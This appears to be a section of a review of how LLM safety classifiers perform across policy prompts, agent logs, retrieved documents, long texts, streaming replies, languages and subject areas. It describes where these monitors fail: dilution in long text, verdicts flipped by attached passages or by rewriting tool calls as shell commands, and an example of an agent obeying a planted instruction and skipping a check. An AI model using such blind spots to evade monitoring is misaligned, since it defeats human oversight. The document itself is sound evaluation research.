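Training clearly makes a difference. In Kazemi Rad and colleagues' test, training on the task raised the per-policy F1 of a small Nemotron model from NVIDIA from 27% to 65%, and that of the Gemma model from 75% to 80%. OpenAI's safeguard models also did much better than the models they came from. But none of these gains can be attributed specifically to prompts with several policies, since the same training may also have helped with single ones. Text-bison and text-unicorn had no training on single policies, and their accuracy still fell. A classifier trained on one policy at a time may lose more accuracy than others when given four, but such training can't be the only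 cause of the drop.

Length and position are hard to separate in most tests because each added policy makes the prompt longer and moves other text further down. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) avoided this problem in *LPG* by keeping the policies the same and changing only their order. They used GuardSet-X, a dataset with policies from particular fields such as education. The consistency column gives the average agreement between verdicts on the same text across orderings.

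| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

When only the order of the rules changed, DynaGuard lost 7.4 points and GuardReasoner gained 6.4. Order evidently affects the verdicts, but changing it doesn't always lower accuracy. Hoover and colleagues had trained DynaGuard on policies with many rules, so such training alone doesn't prevent order from affecting a classifier's verdicts. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival classifier, so an independent repetition would be useful. Users who depend on a combined prompt should probably run this test themselves, which anyone with the models can do in an afternoon.

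The evidence for length as an explanation is weaker. OpenAI's guide gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best length for a policy, based on early testing, but adds that the model can still give reasonable output at around 10,000. Thomas and colleagues found that text-unicorn was less accurate on longer comments even with a single policy in the prompt. This fits the length explanation, but longer comments may also be harder to judge.

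A classifier given several policies may also settle on one and overlook another, or flag a text under a rule that does not apply. Li and colleagues came close to testing this. They took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list and ran the texts again, so that the correct verdict was now "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64% of cases, its reasoning version in 82% and DynaGuard in only 36%. In the other cases DynaGuard apparently still flagged the text, either because it stretched one of the remaining rules or because it judged the text harmful whatever the rules were. If the answer key was incomplete, some of the remaining rules may really have covered the text. The experiment doesn't show whether one broken rule makes a classifier miss a second one. To find out, a tester would need to run texts that break two rules, with both rules in the prompt and with each one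 alone.

OpenAI's guide advises users to define which policy is dominant when a text breaks several, and its sample output has a single field for the category. One category may be enough for a moderation team that wants one reason for removing a post, but under exact-match scoring it would be wrong for every text that breaks two policies.

The answer format can also introduce errors. A classifier that has to write out six verdicts can skip one, add one or attach a verdict to the wrong policy, none of which can happen with a bare "Yes" or "No". Kazemi Rad and colleagues penalised missing verdicts, surplus verdicts and wrong numbering during training, but they don't say how often these errors occurred. In Thomas and colleagues' test, the model gave a one-word answer in both conditions, so a harder format can't explain the drop in performance. However, the meaning of that word changed from "breaks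 this policy" to "breaks one of these policies", which accounts for a good part of the fall on election misinformation.

### What separate calls cost

Checking one policy per call avoids most of these problems, but it costs more. Thomas and colleagues estimated that text-unicorn would need about $762 to check 50,000 comments with the combined prompt and $1,137 with one prompt per policy. The combined prompt saves only a third because the policies make up most of the text, and the user pays for all 40 clauses either way. However, the $1,137 is for prompts with five sample comments each, while the accuracy figures in the table above are for prompts without samples. Without the samples, the price difference would probably be much smaller.

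Separate calls also accumulate false positives. If each of *K* policies wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless texts, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless texts that at least one policy flags is

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

If six policies each have a false positive rate of 2% and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 11.4% of harmless messages. A service with 100,000 harmless messages a day would block or review about 11,400 of them, even though each policy's own rate looks acceptable. The total could range from 2%, if all six policies wrongly flagged the same messages, to 12%, if their errors never overlapped. To keep the total at 2% with independent errors, the user would have to reduce each policy's rate to about 0.34%, which means stricter thresholds and more missed violations. A combined prompt that returns a verdict for each policy has the same problem.

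A combined prompt with one overall verdict may do better here, and Google's figures give slight support for this. Text-unicorn reached 87.5% accuracy on the hate speech test with all four policies in the prompt, so it flagged at most 25% of the harmless comments, even if it caught every hateful one. The four separate prompts had false positive rates of 16.4%, 19.3%, 10.3% and 1.8%. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 41% of the harmless comments. The true figure is probably lower, since an offensive but permitted comment is likely to be flagged under several policies, but it can't be below 19.3%. For a user who only wants to know whether a comment breaks any rule, the combined prompt may therefore have been no worse than four separate calls. Thomas and colleagues compared it with each separate prompt but did not report how it compared with all four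 together.

In a later trial on a real review queue at Google, one combined prompt covering more than 20 policies caught 95.1% of the violating content. This allowed Google to decide 41.5% of the queue automatically and leave the rest to human raters, who could still work out which policy a comment had broken.

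## Do scores for single prompts and responses hold for conversations and agent records?

The text that a safety classifier judges varies at least as much as the policies in its prompt. Developers mostly test classifiers on a single user message or a single reply, but users may give them a chat of forty turns, a question with five retrieved documents attached, or a reply that the AI system is still writing. They may also give them the log of an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a database search or an email program. Some classifiers with good published scores miss nearly all violations in agent logs. Most tests also change the subject matter and the definition of harm, so it is harder to tell how much of this comes from the form of the text.

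### One case in three forms

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) distinguish six ways in which inputs to a classifier can differ. The table applies these distinctions to an invented case. A person who sold a bicycle through an online marketplace asks the marketplace's AI system for the buyer's phone number, to thank her for paying promptly. In the first form, the classifier receives only this request. In the second, it also receives the marketplace's rule against sharing one customer's contact details with another, and a reply that gives the number. In the third, it receives the log of an agent that looks up the order, gets back a record marked "contact details private" and sends the number to the seller.

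| Dimension | Request | Reply under a written rule | Agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier judges | The seller's message | The system's reply | The agent's behaviour |
| Interaction structure | One message | One exchange | A series of tool calls |
| Who acts | User | Assistant | Agent with tools |
| Span of context | The message alone | Message and reply | The whole log |
| Policy | A fixed list of harms | The marketplace's own rule | A fixed list of harms |
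| Format | Plain text | Chat transcript | JSON, a data format for software |

The correct label varies across the three. The request is probably harmless, since the system can decline. The reply clearly breaks the marketplace's rule, although a classifier with a general list of harms might not flag it. In the log, whether there is a violation depends on a note in a database record, which may appear many lines before the message that discloses the number. The classifier needs different information in each case, so success on requests is weak evidence of success on logs.

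### Scores on agent logs and written rules

Pham and colleagues ran several classifiers on three benchmarks. ATBench has 1,000 agent logs, 497 of them unsafe. PolicyGuardBench pairs logs of web-browsing agents with rules, and the classifier decides whether the agent broke the rule. DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues used to test DynaGuard, is a set of conversations with user-written policies.

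The table gives F1 and then the expected calibration error, both on a scale of 0 to 100. To compute this error, testers group verdicts by the classifier's confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. An error of 40 means confidence differs from accuracy by 40 points on average.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts (F1 only) | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
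|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.5 | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 78.9 | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.7 | 8.3 / 35.0 | 8.0 / 37.6 | 70.4 / 15.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B (for agent logs) | – | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B (for rules on agents) | – | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| DynaGuard 4B (for users' policies) | – | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
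| UniGuard 0.6B (retrained Qwen3Guard) | 78.5 | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

The column for ordinary prompts is an average over four public sets of user messages. Pham and colleagues measured this average only for the two 0.6B models. The other two averages use scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025). Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial". The 4B figure comes from its lenient mode, which counts controversial texts as safe.

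Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard do well on ordinary prompts but very badly on ATBench. The specialised models do best on the benchmark that matches their purpose. Pham and colleagues write that each "collapses" on the other benchmarks. PolicyGuard does score just 7.1 on ATBench, but it scores 72.0 on DynaBench, 3.5 points below DynaGuard. Small differences in this table mean little, since *LPG*, by Li and colleagues, reports an F1 of 69.9 for DynaGuard 4B on the original DynaBench, compared with 75.5 here.

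The specialised models also have an advantage on their own benchmarks, because their training reflects how the benchmark's makers distinguish safe from unsafe as well as what the texts look like. PolicyGuard was trained on one part of PolicyGuardBench, and DynaGuard was trained on DynaBench's training set. AgentDoG and ATBench come from overlapping teams.

F1 hides whether a classifier flags too little or too much. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, report recall separately: Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of the unsafe logs and Qwen3Guard 0.4%, or about 19 and 2 of the 497. At the other extreme is a program that flags everything. If a share π of the items is unsafe, its precision is π and its recall is 1, so

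$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Flagging every item gives an F1 of 66.4 on ATBench, exactly UniGuard's score. On PolicyGuardBench, where 42.4% of the pairs are violations, it gives 59.5 if the test portion has the same share, which is about what Llama Guard 3, DynaGuard and AgentDoG scored. F1 can therefore be misleading. Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, had an F1 of 61.9 on ATBench but labelled only 45.3% of the logs correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

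### Does the form cause the low scores?

An ATBench log is unsafe if a risk planted in it takes effect. In one example, an agent follows a hidden instruction, skips a check and posts an unverified summary to a chat channel. Such a log need not contain anything hateful, violent or sexual. PolicyGuardBench is even further from ordinary harm. For example, one of its rules forbids submitting a form without filling in the mandatory fields. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark, and in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* they call the assumption that breaking a policy is the same as being unsafe "unfounded". Qwen3Guard's F1 of 4.3 may therefore mean that it correctly found no harm in many logs that broke a website's rules.

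A clean comparison would use the same events, the same definition of harm and the same label, and change only the form. For ATBench, a tester could describe each unsafe log in one plain sentence, such as "the agent posted a summary without checking it", and give the classifier both versions. If it flagged the sentences but missed the logs, the form would be the cause. If it missed both, the classifier would not be treating such behaviour as harmful. Pham and colleagues did not run such a test.

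Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested one of the six dimensions, format, in isolation. They took steps from agent logs and rewrote only the action being judged, keeping the user's request, the earlier steps and the label the same. The original action gives the tool's name and settings in JSON, and the new versions express the same call as a line of Python code or as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A program did the rewriting, then converted each result back to check that nothing had been lost. As a control, they also added meaningless blank space to the original action to see how often that alone changed the verdict.

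The table gives results for 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders try to plant instructions for the agent.

| Classifier | False positive rate, JSON | Change as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (general model) | 8% | +2.5 |
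| Gemini 3.8 Flash (general model) | 1% | 0.0 |

Format alone can therefore ruin a classifier's usefulness. TS-Guard, which was trained on actions in JSON, blocked 196 harmless steps that it had allowed before they were rewritten as shell commands. StepGuard was also trained on JSON, but its error rates hardly changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they cannot tell from five specialised classifiers which property makes the difference. Three of the five normally judge whole logs or plans and were already inaccurate on single steps, so the TS-Guard result is the most informative. For these rewrites, a 40-line program can fix the problem by converting the commands back to JSON before they reach the classifier, but this wouldn't work for arbitrary code.

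Shell commands made the specialised classifiers flag too much, the opposite of the error on ATBench, where Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard flagged almost nothing in the logs. The experiment also used only agent logs, so it doesn't measure how a classifier's performance changes between prompts and logs.

The Qwen Team's report contains a rougher comparison for another change of form. The team had reasoning models respond to user messages from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and human annotators labelled the output, including the models' long, untidy working notes. The report also gives scores for BeaverTails' ordinary replies, which cover similar subject matter. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 67.9 on the ordinary replies and 72.0 on the reasoning set, ShieldGemma 9B's was 62.4 and 61.1, and WildGuard's was 84.4 and 71.4. The share of unsafe texts may differ between the two sets, which would affect F1,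 but an unfamiliar form evidently doesn't always lower F1 much.

### Retraining on several forms

A retraining experiment is Pham and colleagues' main evidence that form matters. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, kept the original prompts and replies, and had a language model write conversations, agent logs and logs of several cooperating agents based on them. This produced 8,482 texts, about 70% of them agent logs. They then trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on these texts, penalising wrong labels, dissimilar internal representations of the same case, and unjustified confidence.

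The second penalty, called a contrastive loss, is the core of the method. The model turns each text *i* into a list of numbers *z<sub>i</sub>*. If *P(i)* is the set of texts from the same case with the same label, the loss for text *i* is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The denominator sums over the other texts in the training batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near texts from far ones. The loss is small when a prompt about stolen passwords lies closer to the agent log derived from it than to prompts about anything else.

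The retrained model, UniGuard, had an average F1 of 68.7 on the three benchmarks, up from 23.6 before retraining. Its average F1 on eight sets of ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points. Pham and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise harm regardless of its form.

The paper's tests of partial versions of the method suggest a more mixed explanation. Training on the new texts without the contrastive loss or confidence penalty raised the average to 55.7, which is 32 of the 45 points gained. Adding the contrastive loss raised it to 69.2, and adding the confidence penalty as well lowered it slightly to 68.7. The 13.5 points from the contrastive loss are the best support for the paper's explanation, since the training texts were the same with and without it. The other 32 points could come from many things the model learned from the new texts.

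One of these is a new definition of harm. The language model wrote the agent logs to illustrate 14 kinds of failure, including incorrect tool settings and wasteful use of resources. ATBench also has 14 kinds of failure, and both datasets describe each case by risk source, failure mode and real-world harm. So UniGuard, unlike Qwen3Guard, had learned what counts as unsafe in ATBench.

The different forms also don't describe the same event, though this is sensible for training data. The instructions to the language model called for "one new safety case" each time, and for a label that reflects the agent's behaviour instead of the user's request. A harmful prompt could therefore lead to a log labelled safe because the agent handles the problem well.

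Retraining may also have made the model more likely to flag agent logs in general. A model that flags almost nothing can gain more than 50 points of F1 on ATBench by flagging everything. UniGuard probably does better than flagging everything. Its F1 was 75.0 on the 73% of logs for which its confidence exceeded a preset level, so its confidence seems to carry some information. Precision and recall would show whether the model flags more logs in general, but Pham and colleagues report neither. The fall in calibration error, by 35.41 points on average, doesn't show this, because a model that guesses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set.

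The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of retraining can improve a small classifier on these benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that form caused the original failure. Pham and colleagues limit their claim to the forms they studied and caution that their synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones.

### Added documents and long texts

The results for two other changes are easier to interpret because researchers kept the harmful text and its label fixed. One is retrieval, in which an AI system looks up documents and attaches them to the user's question. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five classifiers 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It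 changed 24% of its verdicts, about 90% of them from right to wrong, for a net increase of roughly 19 misses per 100 harmful questions.

The effect on replies was similar. When the researchers attached the passages to the question and left the reply as it was, verdicts on the reply changed in 8.4% of cases. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and judged that 64% made the verdict worse.

A single retrieved passage caused most of the changes in verdicts, and increasing the number to ten caused few more. The passages seem to push classifiers towards "safe". On 1,569 harmless questions, many of which the classifiers had wrongly flagged, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two thirds of these changes were corrections. A user who reads only the false positive rate might therefore think retrieval had improved the classifier. Telling the classifier to ignore the passages reduced the number of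 changes somewhat, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful prompts and replies inside neutral Wikipedia text, making texts of up to about 32,000 words, and measured how many the classifiers still caught.

| Classifier | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
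| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |

Across all 15 classifiers and settings, recall fell by 50 points on average between the shortest and the longest texts. The share of harmless texts that the classifiers correctly passed barely changed, so a test on only harmless texts wouldn't reveal the drop in recall.

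Chen and colleagues also separated the effect of length from that of dilution, which occurs when harmful words make up a smaller share of the text. Recall fell from 85% to 68% when they repeated the harmful text to fill the whole length, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when they surrounded it with encyclopedia articles. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, and less of it from length. Cutting a long text into pieces and checking each one recovers part of the loss but requires more calls.

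These figures are also useful for interpreting the ATBench results, since ATBench logs average about 3,950 tokens, or some 3,000 words. At 4,000 words, Qwen3Guard 8B still caught 80% of the harmful texts in its strict mode and 39% in its lenient mode. On ATBench, a Qwen3Guard model caught 0.4%. Length and dilution can explain only a small part of that failure, so the main candidates are the log format and the different definition of harm. Length may matter more for Llama Guard 3, which caught 26% at 4,000 words and 3.8% on ATBench.

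She and her colleagues found Llama Guard 3 fairly stable when they attached documents, which seems to conflict with its fall from 66% to 38% in the first thousand words of Chen and colleagues' test. Her team's template separates the question from the documents, whereas Chen and colleagues placed the harmful text among unrelated sentences. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though neither team tested it.

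### Conversations and unfinished replies

There is less evidence about conversations in which the risk builds over several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reviews earlier classifiers, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and notes that none of their papers reports conversation-level measures on a benchmark with conversations of the same length. Equal length matters because a classifier could score well by flagging long conversations if the harmful ones in a test set are longer than the harmless ones. The same paper excludes one existing collection from its main comparison because of a length problem.

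Testers also have to decide how to turn verdicts on parts of a conversation into one result. *RealHarm* (2025) describes a test of ten moderation systems on real conversations that had gone wrong. If a system could handle context, the testers replayed each conversation turn by turn. If it couldn't, they submitted the messages one at a time and counted the conversation as unsafe if any message triggered the filter. Under that rule, false positives accumulate over messages as they do over separate policy calls. If the errors are independent, a system that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages will flag 18% of harmless ten-message conversations.

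The same rule applies when a classifier judges a reply while the AI system is still writing it. The Qwen Team released a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that gives a verdict after every token, and claims "only modest performance degradation" compared with the version that reads whole replies. On six public sets of replies, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports an average F1 of 81.0 for the 4B streaming model in strict mode, while the Qwen Team's figures for the 4B whole-reply model average 83.6. The streaming model scored lower on all six sets, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the claim holds for replies of this kind.

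However, F1 does not measure how early a classifier catches a harmful reply, and stopping such replies early is the main reason for streaming. In the streaming tests that *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes, a reply counts as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time, so a classifier that reacts only to the last sentence of a bomb recipe gets full credit. Very early judgments can be wrong, because a reply that begins by describing a dangerous method may go on to warn against it. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking after each sentence as a compromise, since checks after every token often judge incomplete statements and a check at the end comes too late to intervene.

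The loss from streaming is also modest only for fairly short texts. Chen and colleagues tested the streaming and whole-text 8B versions of Qwen3Guard in strict mode. At 250 words, the streaming version caught 85% of the harmful texts and the whole-text version caught 88%. At 16,000 words, the streaming version caught 28% and the whole-text version caught 63%.

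## Do scores hold for other languages, subject areas and newly written prompts?

Even if a classifier was tested on single user messages and a company uses it only on those, the company's messages can differ from the ones in the test set. They may be in Portuguese, concern insider trading, or use wording that no public benchmark contains. Scores can vary widely between subject areas, and the same classifier may catch most cybersecurity violations but hardly any requests for insecure code. Published scores seem to vary little between languages, but the most detailed results come from developers who had trained their classifiers in the languages they tested.

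### OpenAI's table of 14 languages

OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives scores in 14 languages on MMMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam. The models answered the questions as chatbots, with no policy to apply. The larger model's 84.6% in Portuguese therefore doesn't show how well it classifies Portuguese text. OpenAI says the results "do not directly assess performance during content classification".

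At the highest reasoning setting, the larger safeguard model averaged 80.9% on the exam questions and the general model it came from averaged 81.3%, so the safeguard training barely reduced its language ability. Low scores in the table also give some warning about particular languages. The larger model scored only 60.2% in Yoruba, and a model that gets two in five exam questions wrong will probably misread some Yoruba messages too. High scores are less informative, because a model can know chemistry in Portuguese and still miss a Portuguese slur. English is not among the 14 languages, so users can't see how much worse the model does on exam questions in other languages. OpenAI gives no classification score for any single language, so this remains a coverage gap despite the table.

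There is some reason to expect lower scores in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. That study tested chatbots, though, and classifiers have a different task.

### Measured results by language

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested classification directly in 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately. The team collected 17 laws, drafts and guidelines on AI and had GPT-5 extract rules from each in its original language. Language models then wrote texts in the same language, some that broke the rules and some that followed them. The table gives F1 scores for BabelGuard-7B, a classifier which the team trained on part of this data.

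| Type of text | English | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple queries | 0.96 | 0.95 (German, Korean, Spanish) | 0.99 (French) |
| Queries in professional language | 0.92 | 0.88 (French) | 0.93 (Portuguese) |
| Chatbot responses | 0.66 | 0.62 (German) | 0.68 (French, Spanish) |

The type of text matters far more here than the language. French has the highest score on simple queries and the lowest on professionally worded ones, so the small differences between languages may be mostly noise. However, BabelGuard had trained on queries in all 13 settings, and none of those settings uses a language with as little training text as Yoruba. The Chinese part also has 157 rules from five documents, while the Turkish part has 10 from one draft bill, so a difference between their scores could come from either the language or the rules. Translating the same texts into every language would isolate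 the effect of language, but translated slang and insults often sound unnatural.

*IndicGuard* (2026) reports similarly small gaps for a classifier built for English and ten Indic languages. Its F1 on user prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other languages, and the gap on responses was also about one point. These results are good evidence that training can bring scores in other languages close to those in English, but they don't show how a classifier performs in a language its developers neglected.

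Rival classifiers seem to differ in how well their scores hold across languages. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) extended three benchmarks to five more languages. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner, both built on Meta's Llama models, lost less accuracy in Bengali and Hindi than classifiers with other base models. Written reasoning could widen the gap between languages, and gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it answers, which is another reason to test it directly. All three papers present their own classifiers, so none is a fully disinterested test.

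### Rivals on the developers' own benchmark

Zhao and colleagues also ran 11 other classifiers on BabelSafe but do not report those results by language. The table shows F1 for four of them and for BabelGuard. The last column is an average over six multilingual benchmarks that other teams built.

| Classifier | BabelSafe, simple queries | BabelSafe, professional language | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
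| BabelGuard-7B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

BabelGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen, another multilingual classifier, by 56 points on the professionally worded queries but by only 5 on other teams' benchmarks. Even the 5-point lead is somewhat inflated, because BabelGuard's training data included 50,000 items from two of those benchmarks' training sets. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on BabelSafe alone, its average was 0.79.

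Much of the gap on BabelSafe comes from how the test was set up. BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each text, while the other classifiers used their own fixed lists of harms. Many of the rules are duties for companies, such as keeping a human in charge of an AI system, and Llama Guard's list has nothing comparable. Llama Guard's F1 of 0.06 therefore mostly reflects a different definition of harm, as with the agent logs in the previous section.

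The comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard is fairer because both models were given the rule, but BabelGuard had also trained on examples for the same rules. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues left 10% of the rules out of BabelGuard's training and tested an early version on texts about those rules. With the rule in the prompt, it scored 0.83 on simple queries, 0.82 on professionally worded ones and 0.59 on responses. On the whole benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.85, 0.84 and 0.61. The texts differ, and the omitted rules may be harder. Still, BabelGuard's lead seems to depend on having trained on the rules in the test, so a company that writes its own rules may not see it.

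*LionGuard 2* (2025) compared its classifier with six other moderation systems somewhat more fairly. Its developers mapped every system's categories onto six common harms, ignored predictions outside them, and used 16 public benchmarks and one internal test set. Their own system still generally outperformed the others, but readers can check most of that result using the public benchmarks.

### Eight subject areas

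In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on eight subject areas, without promoting one of their own. (The benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier above.) They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines and codes of conduct for lawyers. Language models then wrote violations of each rule and about as many harmless items on the same topics. The table gives F1 for five classifiers in six of the areas.

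| Classifier | Messaging | Human resources (service firms) | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.638 | 0.850 |
| WildGuard | 0.760 | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.802 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.612 | 0.274 | 0.496 | 0.442 | 0.138 | 0.816 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.467 | 0.482 | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.518 |
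| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.387 | 0.305 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.253 | 0.513 |

Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 0.423 over all areas, but that average is a poor guide to its score in any one area. It scored about twice the average on security and a third of it on requests for code. The best choice of classifier also depends on the area. WildGuard scored higher than Granite Guardian on messaging but lower in the other five areas.

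The differences are just as large within a single area. On the rules for Instagram, the 19 classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Weighting these two categories equally would give an average of 0.494. A forum that deals mainly with racist posts could expect better than that, and a dating site that deals mainly with fake profiles could expect much worse. Kang and colleagues' Instagram test has 23 categories, so a very low score for one of them barely changes the average.

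An average score can rise while the score for one category falls. From the first Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4, the average on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, with large gains on misinformation and cybersecurity. But the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in Llama Guard 3 to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4, so a user who filters only hate speech may get worse results from the newer model.

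The steady scores of Llama Guard 3 1B look like reliability but are what guessing would produce. If a classifier flags a random share *q* of a test set in which half the items are violations, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is *q*, so

$$F_1 = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

With the model's recall as *q*, the formula gives its F1 to within 0.01 in every column of the table. Zhao and colleagues' results on BabelSafe support the same conclusion, since the model flagged roughly 45% of both the violations and the harmless texts. Kang and colleagues cite the model's higher average, 0.485 against 0.423 for the 8B version, as evidence that smaller classifiers aren't always worse. That is weak evidence, because flagging every text would have scored 0.667.

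Some of the lowest scores again come from differences between the classifier's policies and the benchmark's. Google's policies for ShieldGemma don't mention insider trading or forged court documents. If Kang and colleagues ran it with those policies, its score of 0.019 in finance is unsurprising, and a user could get a better result by writing a finance policy. Most of the benchmark's rules come from Western institutions and global platforms, and language models wrote its texts, so classifiers may score differently on real messages in the same subject area.

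### Overlap between training and test data

A public benchmark can overstate a classifier's performance if the classifier was trained on the test items. Developers collect training data from many public sources, which may include a benchmark that has been online for a year. The classifier can then label test items correctly because it has memorized them. Paraphrases of test items in the training data have a similar effect and are harder to find than exact copies.

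Zhao and colleagues' check of BabelSafe is a good example of how to look for test queries that copy or reword training queries. They first searched for identical texts, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, and found none. Then they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers whose similarity can be measured, to match each test query with the most similar training query about the same rule. Fourteen pairs reached their threshold for review, but none was the same request in different words.

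Even a test set without duplicates can favour a classifier that has trained on similar material, as BabelGuard's results on the omitted rules suggest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines this problem using 105,000 prompts from public datasets, about half of which are attempts to manipulate an AI system. Of the 17 datasets in its main test, 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise one of these datasets by its style and infer the label from that.

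An ordinary random split puts part of every dataset into the training data, so a classifier can score well by learning features specific to each dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this by training on 16 datasets and testing on the remaining one. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the random split inflated the AUC by up to 8.4 points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two classifiers. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

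*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten classifiers and found much lower accuracy on newly written prompts than on public ones. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could the mix of prompts, since nearly all the new ones were harmful and many of the public ones were harmless.

### A fall from 1.000 to 0.000

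Neves and colleagues report that a detector from the company Protect AI had an F1 of 1.000 on their own 50-item test set and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation, since their 50 items may overlap with public data, and as a complete failure to generalise to newer attacks.

But the two tests measure different things. The Protect AI detector is meant to flag prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. The 50 items include such texts, but the harmful items in JBB-Behaviors are mostly direct requests for harmful content and don't try to override anything. By the detector's definition, "no injection" is the right answer for a plain request to write malware. A flawless injection detector would therefore have a recall of zero on this test and an F1 of zero, which is what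 Neves and colleagues found. Protect AI also warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that the model "does not detect jailbreak attacks" (attempts to talk an AI system out of its safety rules).

The mismatch explains the zero without memorisation, but it doesn't fully explain the perfect score. The 50 items also include jailbreaks, which the detector supposedly can't recognise. It may have learned some of them in training, because its download page, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, lists a public dataset of jailbreak prompts among its tags. Neves and colleagues don't report checking the detector's training data for near-duplicates of their items, so overlap is possible but unproven. Chance may also have helped, because a detector that is wrong 4% of the time would get all 50 items right about once in eight attempts.

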